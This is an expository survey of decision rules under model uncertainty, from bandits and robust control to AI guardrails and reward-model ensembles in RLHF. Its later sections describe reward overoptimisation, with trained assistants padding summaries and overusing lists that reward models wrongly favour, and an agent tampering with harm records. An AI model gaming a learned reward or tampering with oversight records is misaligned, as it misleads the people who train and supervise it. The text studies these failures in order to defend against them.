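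Tempering does not change which model wins in the long run. In the self-refuting bandit, it multiplies both average changes by $\alpha$, so the better arm still gets 66% of the pulls. In the self-confirming bandit, it reduces the role of luck, which helps only if the agent starts on the right side of the zero-change point. For an agent who starts at even odds, the small-step approximation shows that $\alpha=0.1$ lowers the chance of locking on to the worse arm from about 26% to about 1%. If the agent instead starts with a probability of 0.2 on the arm-1 model, the same tempering raises that chance from 59% to 79%.

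In *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*, Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) study problems with a continuous range of actions. Earlier regret proofs inflated the posterior variance as a technical device. They show that inflating the variance amounts to Thompson sampling from a fractional posterior, and they derive regret bounds for it. Their theorem requires the prior to give enough probability to functions close to the true one, so it does not cover cases where every candidate is far from the truth.

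**A catch-all hypothesis** reserves some probability for "none of the above". Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, and "none of the above" makes no predictions, but we can use a broad model to supply them. Suppose we add a ninth model to the list of eight, with a prior probability of 1% and an unknown mean that has a normal prior centred on 4.5 with a standard deviation of 3. After about 75 typical observations, its posterior probability exceeds that of the model with mean 3, and its estimate of the mean approaches 3.4.

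This works because the broad model includes the truth, which makes the problem M-closed. It doesn't protect against something nobody thought of. Stainforth and colleagues imagine a lifelong resident of Spain who visits South Africa expecting different speed limits but not that people drive on the left. A vague catch-all can still remind the decision maker that the other probabilities are conditional. But it can affect a choice only if someone uses judgement to assign it a value for each action, as the software company's staff did.

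**Checking predictions against new data** tests a model directly instead of comparing it with other models. If 100 new observations average 3.4, that average is four standard errors above the mean-3 model's prediction and six below the mean-4 model's. Both models fail, whatever their posterior probabilities. A related method, conformal prediction, builds intervals from a model's errors on held-out examples. Tangsali and colleagues explain that these intervals reach the chosen coverage without assuming a particular error distribution, provided that the new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

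A failed check does not identify a better model. With enough data, every approximate model will fail a check, so someone has to judge how large an error matters for the decision. Checks also need data from the conditions in which the decision maker will act, and long-range climate projections lack such data.

In the self-refuting bandit, comparing rewards with predictions would quickly reveal the problem. After 100 pulls of each arm, the average rewards would be about five and seven standard errors below the predictions of the models that recommend those arms. In the self-confirming bandit, an agent stuck on arm 2 would notice nothing, because arm 2 keeps yielding the predicted 0.3. Only pulls of arm 1 could expose the error. The agent's model predicts that 100 pulls of arm 1 would yield 30 less reward than 100 pulls of arm 2, but they would actually yield 20 more.

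## Turning disagreement between models into a recommendation

Suppose the agency that is considering more job training now has three causal models of its programme. In model 1, training gives people skills that employers want. In model 2, it helps only the most motivated applicants, who would fill a small pilot but not a full programme. In model 3, it keeps people out of work while they study and teaches them nothing useful. The table gives the net benefit of each option in millions, already averaged over luck within each model:

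| Option | Model 1 (probability 0.6) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expansion | 10 | 0 | −30 |
| Pilot | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each option is best under a different model. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which uses the same model averaging already applied to causal graphs, but with payoffs in place of losses. If $p_m$ is the probability of model $m$ and $U(a,m)$ is the value of action $a$ when that model is true, the agency should choose the action with the highest $\sum_m p_m\,U(a,m)$.

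A risk-neutral decision maker, who cares only about the average payoff, can use the figures in the table as they stand. Expansion is worth $6+0-3=3$ and the pilot is worth 2.5, so the agency should expand.

For a single choice, only the expected payoff under the posterior matters to a risk-neutral agency. A project certain to bring in 3 million would rank level with an expansion that has the same expected payoff but one chance in ten of losing 30 million. The same algebra led Kyburg to dismiss probabilities of probabilities. The spread of the posterior matters only if the agency can learn something before a later choice, is averse to risk, or distrusts the probabilities.

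The agency can easily include risk aversion by giving losses more weight than gains. If it counts each million lost twice as heavily as a million gained, expansion is worth $6-6=0$ and the pilot is worth 2.3, so it should run the pilot. This is still expected utility, with a different scale for the payoffs.

Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of the rule in 1954. It rests on the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options have the same result in some event, what that result is should not affect how we rank them. The main objection is that the rule's recommendation can depend on probabilities that nobody knows precisely. If the agency raised the probability of model 3 from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowered the other two in proportion, the rule would recommend the pilot, because the break-even probability is 0.116. Defenders can reply that the other rules also need inputs that are hard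 to justify, such as a set of admissible models or a degree of caution.

### What it is worth to find out

If the agency could learn which model is true before choosing, it would expand under model 1, run the pilot under model 2 and do nothing under model 3, for an average of $6+0.3+0=6.3$. Perfect information is therefore worth up to $6.3-3=3.3$ million. In general, the value of seeing a signal $s$ before acting is

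$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[U(a,m)\mid s]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[U(a,m)].$$

This is never negative for someone who maximises expected utility, because they can always ignore the signal.

Most of the 3.3 comes from learning whether model 3 is true. A study that showed only that would be worth 3.0, while one that showed only whether model 2 is true would be worth 0.3. Suppose an imperfect survey gives a warning 80% of the time if model 3 is true and 10% of the time otherwise. The agency would run the pilot after a warning and expand if there was none, for an average of 4.91, which is 1.91 more than without the survey.

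The chance to learn can also change the first choice. Suppose the payoffs are yearly, the agency plans for two years, and it cannot undo an expansion. Expanding now has an expected payoff of 6 over the two years. If a pilot reveals the true model by the end of the first year, starting with the pilot has an expected payoff of $2.5+6.3=8.8$. The pilot is better here because it keeps other options open. If the agency could undo an expansion after a year and would learn as much from it as from the pilot, expanding first would bring 9.3 and again be the better choice.

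Thompson sampling would draw one of the three models and act on it, expanding with probability 0.6, running the pilot with probability 0.3 and doing nothing with probability 0.1. Its expected payoff for one year is 2.55. Giving up 0.45 in expected payoff makes sense only if the result can inform later choices.

### Worst cases and regrets

Maximin ignores the model probabilities and chooses the action with the best worst case. The worst cases are −30, −2 and 0, so the agency does nothing. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave a more general version, which evaluates an action by its lowest expected utility over a set $C$ of probability distributions:

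$$V(a)=\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)].$$

A version of Ellsberg's experiment with two urns of 100 balls motivated Gilboa and Schmeidler. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black in unknown proportions. People prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this preference by proposing that people know too little about the second urn to settle on one distribution, so they consider several and judge each bet by the distribution that is worst for it.

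They prove that a person's choices fit this formula if and only if they satisfy a short list of conditions. One is aversion to uncertainty, which means that if two bets are equally attractive, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. With the second urn, a bet of 100 on either red or black might win nothing, but half of each bet pays 50 whatever happens.

Under maximin over the three models, the agency would do nothing even if model 3 had a probability of one in a million. Choosing a smaller set $C$ can avoid this problem. Suppose the agency trusts the 0.6 for model 1 but has no idea how the other 0.4 divides between models 2 and 3. The worst case for each option then puts all of the 0.4 on model 3. Expansion is worth $6-12=-6$, the pilot is worth $2.4-0.8=1.6$, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agency runs the pilot. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform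 Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the same idea to learning agents, which average over uncertainty they can express as probabilities and take the worst case over the rest.

Minimax regret, which Gilboa and Schmeidler trace to Savage's 1954 book, compares each action with the best one available under the same model:

$$\arg\min_a\max_m\Big[\max_b U(b,m)-U(a,m)\Big].$$

Expansion has regrets of 0, 1 and 30 under the three models, the pilot 6, 0 and 2, and nothing 10, 1 and 0. The largest regrets are 30, 6 and 10, so the agency runs the pilot. (Averaging regrets instead of taking the largest would bring back expected utility. The average regret of expansion is 3.3, which is also the value of perfect information.)

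The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in medicine and public policy, where data often narrow a treatment's effect only to a range. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures somewhere between 30% and 80%. Giving everyone the old treatment could lose up to 30 cures per hundred patients, and giving everyone the new one could lose up to 20. Minimax regret assigns the new treatment to 60% of patients, which limits the possible loss to 12 cures per hundred, whereas maximin assigns it to no one.

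Minimax regret is strange in that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the agency could also sell its training centre, which would pay −20 under models 1 and 2 and 9 under model 3. Selling has a largest regret of 30, so the agency will not do it. But the best available payoff under model 3 is now 9, which raises the pilot's largest regret to 11. Doing nothing still has a largest regret of 10, so the agency now does nothing instead of running the pilot. Defenders reply that regret is meant to measure how much the agency loses by not knowing which model is right, and that this loss depends on the options available. The reply explains why the choice changes, but it doesn't help the agency decide which far-fetched options belong on its list.

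### Caution that still uses the probabilities

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule between averaging and maximin. The decision maker first works out the expected utility of an action under each model, then applies an increasing function $\varphi$ to each result, and only then averages:

$$V(a)=\sum_m p_m\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_m[u(a)]\big).$$

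If $\varphi$ is a straight line, this ranks actions by their ordinary average. If $\varphi$ bends downwards, disagreement among models lowers an action's value. Klibanoff and colleagues single out $\varphi(x)=-\tfrac1\alpha e^{-\alpha x}$, for which aversion to ambiguity is constant. The sure payoff that would be as good as the action is then

$$-\frac1\alpha\ln\sum_m p_m\,e^{-\alpha U(a,m)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, this is −9.3 for expansion and 2.3 for the pilot, so the agency runs the pilot. It would do the same for any $\alpha$ between about 0.007 and 1.09. It would expand for smaller $\alpha$ and do nothing for larger $\alpha$, as under maximin.

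This differs from risk aversion because it affects only uncertainty about models. The same agency could value a lottery at the full 3 million if it had the same prizes as expansion and known chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Klibanoff and colleagues distinguish the two because a best guess of 20% is less well informed than knowing that a lottery has a 20% chance, and some people want to be more careful with the guess. They also object that in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a larger set $C$ could reflect either less information or more caution given the same information. Separating $p_m$ from $\varphi$ avoids this confusion.

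The separation relies on bets about which model is right, and these may be impossible to settle. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the same formula from preferences among ordinary uncertain options. It studies a special case in which the decision maker believes data could reveal the true model. That case would exclude equivalent causal graphs if the agency could collect only observational records.

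Robust control starts from one approximating model and considers what would happen if it were slightly wrong. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe this as a game against an imaginary malevolent opponent, who changes the probabilities from $q$ to $p$ to make the chosen action do badly but pays a penalty for moving far:

$$V(a)=\min_p\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]+\lambda\,K(p,q)\Big\}.$$

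$K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger fear of error. If the agency takes $q$ to be its three model probabilities, the solution is the formula for constant ambiguity aversion with $\alpha=1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$, the opponent raises the probability of model 3 from 0.10 to 0.79 if the agency chooses expansion, but only to 0.15 if it chooses the pilot. If the agency finds 0.79 absurd, it has a reason to choose a larger $\lambda$.

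Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that decision rules that use many possible distributions raise the question of how to choose the set. They answer that robust control needs only one model and a number for how far to stray from it. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) suggests setting that number using detection error probabilities, which measure how often someone using the available data would fail to distinguish the original model from the distorted one. The decision maker then need not guard against distortions that would have been easy to detect in the data.

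None of these rules separates disagreement among the listed models from the concern that all of them are wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) does so by letting the opponent choose any listed model and then distort it. If outcomes under a model are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's cautious value is $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda=10$ and a standard deviation of 3, the pilot's worst value falls from −2 to −2.45. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the rule becomes maximin over the list. Maximin is therefore the special case in which the decision-maker is cautious about which model is right but trusts that one of them is.

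| Rule | Expansion | Pilot | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | Expansion |
| Worst payoff | −30 | −2 | 0 | Nothing |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 30 | 6 | 10 | Pilot |
| Smooth ambiguity, $\alpha=0.1$, or robust control, $\lambda=10$ | −9.3 | 2.3 | 0 | Pilot |
| Thompson sampling, chance of choosing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Random |

### Refusing free information

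Critics of ambiguity aversion object that it can make someone pay to avoid free information. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, shows how. Someone who follows maximin can bet on "red or yellow" or on "blue or yellow", and either bet pays 10 if it wins. "Blue or yellow" has a known 2/3 chance of winning, while "red or yellow" could have a chance as low as 1/3, so they choose "blue or yellow", which has an expected value of 6.67.

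Suppose somebody will tell them, before they bet, whether the marble is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of blue is between 0 and 2/3, so they will prefer red. They can therefore foresee choosing "red or yellow", whose worst expected value is 3.33. They would pay up to 3.33 not to be told.

One reply is that they should choose a plan in advance and keep to it. Information then cannot hurt them, because they can plan to bet on blue or yellow whatever they hear. But once they learn that the marble isn't yellow, keeping to that plan requires acting against their preference.

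In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found another solution by describing sets of distributions for which maximin decisions never reverse, provided that the order in which information arrives is fixed. Such a set must combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the rest. For the urn, this includes a zero chance of yellow together with certainty of red, so to be consistent the person must ignore the knowledge that only 30 of the 90 marbles are red. Hansen and colleagues report that robust control can give the same decisions whether the decision maker plans everything at the start or decides step by step.

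The problem doesn't arise when the information reveals the true model, because under every rule in the table the agency then does at least as well in each model as it would without the information. With $\alpha=0.1$ it would pay about 3.0 million to learn the true model, slightly less than the risk-neutral agency, because the pilot already protects it if model 3 is true.

### Blocking what one plausible theory calls harmful

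Some decision makers want to maximise the average outcome but never take certain risks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail for AI systems that checks each proposed action against several theories of the world. The paper considers a set of theories that all fit the data, one of which is correct. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct theory predicts. The highest probability of harm under any of the theories cannot be lower than the true one, but it may come from a very implausible theory.

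They therefore consult only theories that are probable enough. Rank the theories by posterior probability, $q_1\ge q_2\ge\dots$, and keep theory $n$ if

$$q_n\ge\beta\,(q_1+\dots+q_n).$$

The guardrail blocks an action if any remaining theory gives it a probability of harm above a chosen threshold. Let $p^*$ be the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\beta<\delta p^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every time and for every action:

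$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\le\max_{\text{remaining theories}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory}).$$

The proof uses the fact that, if the data come from the true theory, one divided by its posterior probability does not rise on average. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$, for the same reason that you can't expect to profit from a share whose price is not expected to rise. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta p^*$. Since this is more than $\beta$ and the sum in brackets is at most 1, the true theory then always stays in the set.

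If harm means a loss of more than 10 million, the agency's guardrail blocks expansion whenever $\beta$ is at most 0.1, because model 3 then stays in the set. The agency can still choose the pilot, which has the better average of the two remaining options. If model 3 started with a probability of 0.1, a 95% guarantee would require $\beta$ below 0.005. With a million equally probable theories, the same guarantee would require $\beta$ below 0.00000005, so the guardrail would have to take some very improbable theories into account.

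Bengio and colleagues also have a rule for independent observations from a fixed distribution. It uses only the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. With enough data, that estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. The rule can be very cautious, because the estimate from a theory with a posterior of only 0.001 is used if every other theory puts the probability of harm at exactly zero.

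The experiment tested the guardrails on a ten-armed bandit that "explodes", ending the episode, when a reward exceeds a threshold. Each arm's mean reward depends on ten known features and on which of 1,024 possible weight vectors is true. Each setting was run for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With a low $\beta$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\beta$ near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to plain averaging, except where the guarantee itself is worth a large loss of reward.

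A threshold on each action also doesn't limit the total risk. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, many explosions occurred when the threshold allowed a 10% chance of harm at each step. Over 25 steps at that level of risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on a countable list with positive prior probability, that someone has defined harm, and that the posterior is exact. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, objects that the guarantee depends entirely on the first assumption, and that checking it would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem again. This objection is slightly overstated, since showing that a long list contains an adequate theory is easier than finding out which one it is. But if the list doesn't contain one, the bound fails, and the posterior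 concentrates on the least inaccurate theory available, which may badly underestimate harm.

Two theories can also agree on all the data and differ about harm. For example, one might predict when harm occurs and the other when somebody records it. Data collected while the recording system works cannot show which theory is correct. The guardrail keeps both if $\beta$ is small enough, so it could block a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the correct theory counts tampering as harmful.

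*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the idea to uncertainty about what a safety rule means. The guardrail would account for several plausible interpretations of a written rule and could steer towards an option that is safe under all of them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, return to a single averaged probability. Their guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log odds of harm by more than a threshold. An increase from 1% to 2%, for example, raises the log odds by 0.70. Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose answers steer events towards harm. They argue that this is unlikely if training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. The guarantee is relative to the posterior,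 so it doesn't cover hazards the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from Bengio's organisation, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes.

Other work addresses what an agent should do when a cautious rule blocks it. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent has a budget for total harm and a fallback policy known to be safe. Before each action, it adds up the harm so far, the harm from the action and a pessimistic estimate of the harm from using the fallback afterwards. If these are 4, 2 and 5, the total of 11 exceeds a budget of 10, so the agent switches to the fallback immediately. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a trusted mentor when uncertainty makes optimising risky. The paper proves that regret relative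 to the best mentor grows more slowly than time, and that the agent's own policy will not trigger any given simple event before a mentor has done so. Nobody can run this agent yet because it uses a prior over all computable environments and still needs a computable approximation.

### Choosing an algorithm with an ensemble of simulators

The average payoff over several models can differ from the payoff under the average model, so the opening result, that only the average counts, does not justify using a single best-fitting model. Suppose a robot has two possible controllers. In a simulator with the robot's estimated weight, the first scores 10.0 and the second 9.5. If the true weight is 10% higher or lower, they score 8.0 and 9.4. A risk-neutral engineer should choose the first controller if she is sure of the weight, but the second if she thinks the estimate is probably off by 10% in either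 direction.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in the choice of a learning algorithm. For example, someone with a small set of past data may want to decide how much a bandit algorithm should explore. The usual method fits one simulator to the data, runs each candidate algorithm in it and picks the one with the best score. The alternative refits the simulator many times to resampled data and picks the candidate with the best average score across the ensemble.

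Guo and colleagues show that if the simulator parameters have uncertainty $\Sigma$ around their estimate $\hat\lambda$, the average score of a candidate is approximately

$$J(\hat\lambda)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla^2J(\hat\lambda)\,\Sigma\big).$$

The second term is negative for a candidate that loses more from simulator error in one direction than it gains from error in the other. The ensemble therefore penalises such fragile candidates without added risk aversion.

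In bandit problems, exploring too little can increase regret much more than exploring too much. Let $\theta$ control how much an upper confidence bound rule or Thompson sampling explores, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the rewards. With two arms and normal rewards, regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $T^{1-\theta/\sigma^2}$ if $\theta$ is below $\sigma^2$, and like $\ln T$ otherwise. Setting $\theta$ to half of $\sigma^2$ therefore makes regret grow like $\sqrt T$, while setting it to twice $\sigma^2$ only doubles the logarithmic term.

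Guo and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the ensemble never selects less exploration than the single simulator. As the past data grow, the probability is at least 1/4 that regret grows as a power of $T$ with the single simulator but logarithmically with the ensemble. In simulations with 25 past observations and 5,000 rounds, the ensemble lowered average regret. It also cut the variance of regret from 1,137 to 573 for the upper confidence bound rule and from 869 to 363 for Thompson sampling.

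They then tried two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The task was to choose the weights of a training reward, which balances staying upright, moving forward and saving effort. There were 25 candidates for the hopper and 30 for the walker. The ensemble had 12 simulators with different masses, friction and damping, and both methods got 12 training runs per candidate. The table gives the average success of the chosen candidate over 300 repetitions:

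| Robot | Past episodes | Single simulator | Ensemble | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 0.933 | 0.956* | 0.991 |
| Hopper | 80 | 0.965 | 0.971 | 0.991 |
| Hopper | 320 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| Walker | 20 | 0.585 | 0.594 | 0.689 |
| Walker | 80 | 0.594 | 0.616* | 0.689 |
| Walker | 320 | 0.590 | 0.610* | 0.689 |

Asterisks mark statistically significant differences. The gains are small on average but larger among the worst results. With 20 episodes on the hopper, the tenth percentile of success rose from 0.764 to 0.930. The "real" robot in these tests was a simulation that differed from the others only in the three uncertain quantities, so the family of simulators included the true model. Guo and colleagues leave to future work the case where the robot differs from every simulator in some other way.

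### Telling the person who decides

Often, an analyst runs the models and somebody else makes the decision. A report that gives only a recommendation to expand and an expected gain of 3 million omits the one-in-ten chance of losing 30 million. According to EA Forum's *Model uncertainty*, showing such uncertainty lets other people challenge the estimates and lets the analyst draw more careful conclusions from them.

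The agency's director would need the payoff table, with a plain description of what each model assumes and where its probability came from. The most useful addition is probably that expansion is best on average only if model 3 has a probability below about 12%, the break-even point. A director with no opinion on the right degree of ambiguity aversion may still have a good idea of whether 12% is too low for model 3. The director can also use the values of information to decide what to study next, since almost all of the benefit comes from testing model 3.

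An analyst can also separate conclusions that follow from the models alone from those that depend on an attitude to uncertainty. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's worst case. In the example, no option beats another under all three models, so the models alone do not settle the choice. If a smaller pilot paid 3, 0 and −4 under the three models, the analyst could drop it without consulting the director, because the original pilot is better under each one.

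The report should also mention the chance that no model fits, especially for rare disasters. Suppose a model estimates the risk of an accident at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the chance that the model is wrong.

A director who sees three conflicting models in a payoff table can pick the one that supports what they already wanted. Showing the averaged payoffs next to the separate ones makes this harder to do unnoticed.

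## Uncertainty about learned rewards in language model systems

In most of the examples so far, the decision maker can see the reward, such as whether a patient recovers or a visitor clicks. The quality of a chatbot's answer is harder to observe, and training a chatbot takes more judgements than people can supply. Developers therefore train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

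The data are comparisons. A person reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model from 1952 turns a difference in reward into a probability:

$$P(y_2\text{ preferred to }y_1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}.$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Developers choose the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

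This formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the result. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the lowest of several reward models' scores for an answer therefore means little if each model has its own zero point. They add a small penalty during fitting that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

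### Why hard optimisation finds the errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the answers and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring answer out of 100 then scores 3.5 above the average answer but is only 1.8 better. About half of the apparent gain is error, because choosing the highest score also selects answers that the reward model overrates.

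True quality still rises with $n$ in this example, but it can also fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual course of overoptimisation, in which the score and the true quality improve together for a while, and then quality drops while the score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely because it changes the language model, so that its answers become less and less like the ones people compared. The reward model's errors can be much larger on these unfamiliar answers.

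Developers commonly limit this by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,K(\pi,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution over answers, $\pi_0$ is the original model's, and $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty keeps the answers in familiar territory, but it discourages real improvements as much as false ones.

### Three ways to score an answer

An ensemble gives the developer some idea of which scores to distrust:

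1. Train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds.
2. Score each answer with all of them.
3. Combine the scores into one number, and optimise the language model against that.

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance among the members. Here are two answers to the same prompt, with $\lambda=0.5$:

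| Answer | Rewards from five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.80 |
| B | 4, 4, 3, 3, −1 | 2.6 | −1 | 0.88 |

The mean favours B, and the other two rules favour A. With the variance penalty, the choice changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.2.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from the robust-control formula used earlier for the training agency:

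$$-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. At $\beta=1$, the formula gives 1.80 for A and 0.56 for B. The variance penalty is accurate for A but too small for B, whose rewards are far from normal. The penalty can also be too large when $\lambda$ is large. At $\lambda=2$, B's score is −4.28, although no member scored it below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, even though a variance estimated from five members is typically off by about 71%.

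They also find a Bayesian argument for raising uncertain rewards, so uncertainty alone is not a reason for pessimism. If we treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as proportional to the probability that an answer is optimal and average that over the uncertainty, both minus signs in the formula become plus signs. B's reward then rises to 3.40 instead of falling.

A prior can supply one. Suppose the quality of answers has mean 0 and variance 1, and the variance among the members' scores is used as the variance of the error in the score. The posterior mean is then the score divided by one plus that variance, which gives 1.43 for A and 0.59 for B. A developer with the right posterior would need no further penalty, because the expected quality of the chosen answer would equal its posterior mean no matter how many answers there were to choose from. An ordinary ensemble average lacks this correction, and the cautious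 rules partly make up for its absence.

### The first experiments

Using a method introduced by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, Coste and colleagues had a reward model with 7 billion parameters label pairs of answers in place of human judges. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

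With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, measured by the large model's scores. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or penalising variance avoided it. In reinforcement learning, those two rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

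Disagreement among the ensemble members helps explain the result. With noisy labels, the disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had produced answers that only some members rated highly. Ensembles of four and five did about equally well, and clearly better than ensembles of three.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Yet on two of the three tasks, when reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time.

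They then built ensembles of five for choosing summaries. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single, on average | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90% |

Both ensembles used the mean, which usually performed at or near the top. The minimum did worse than the alternatives.

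Even the more varied ensembles encouraged some undesirable behaviors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all the ensemble members rewarded the behavior. If five members all give a padded summary a reward of 4, the mean and minimum rewards are both 4 and the variance penalty is zero.

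### What later work adds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that every member shares. Suppose every member overrates answers formatted as lists by 2 points. The scores would be the same if those answers really were 2 points better and the members rated them correctly. The developer needs outside evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as a person's verdict or a mathematical answer that can be checked.

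As with climate models, shared errors make an ensemble less useful than its size suggests. In tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies an average correlation between their errors of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

This limits how far an ensemble can offset a wider search. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overstatement of the best of $K$ answers by $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the errors are normally distributed, $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's average error. Going from 32 answers to 1,024 doubles $\ln K$, so $v$ would have to halve to keep the bound the same. That would take the equivalent of three independent members, which no number of members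 like these could provide.

They also tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a small language model that was right only about 3% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score solved 10.0% of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single reward model. The minimum and the variance penalty each reached 10.8%, but no rule differed from the mean by more than chance could explain. Using all five models raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model. These results seem to support using an ensemble more than they support any particular way of combining its scores, though they come from one task with few correct answers to find.

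*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models reduces overoptimisation. If the members share a bias, however, training converges to the language model that is best under the biased reward.

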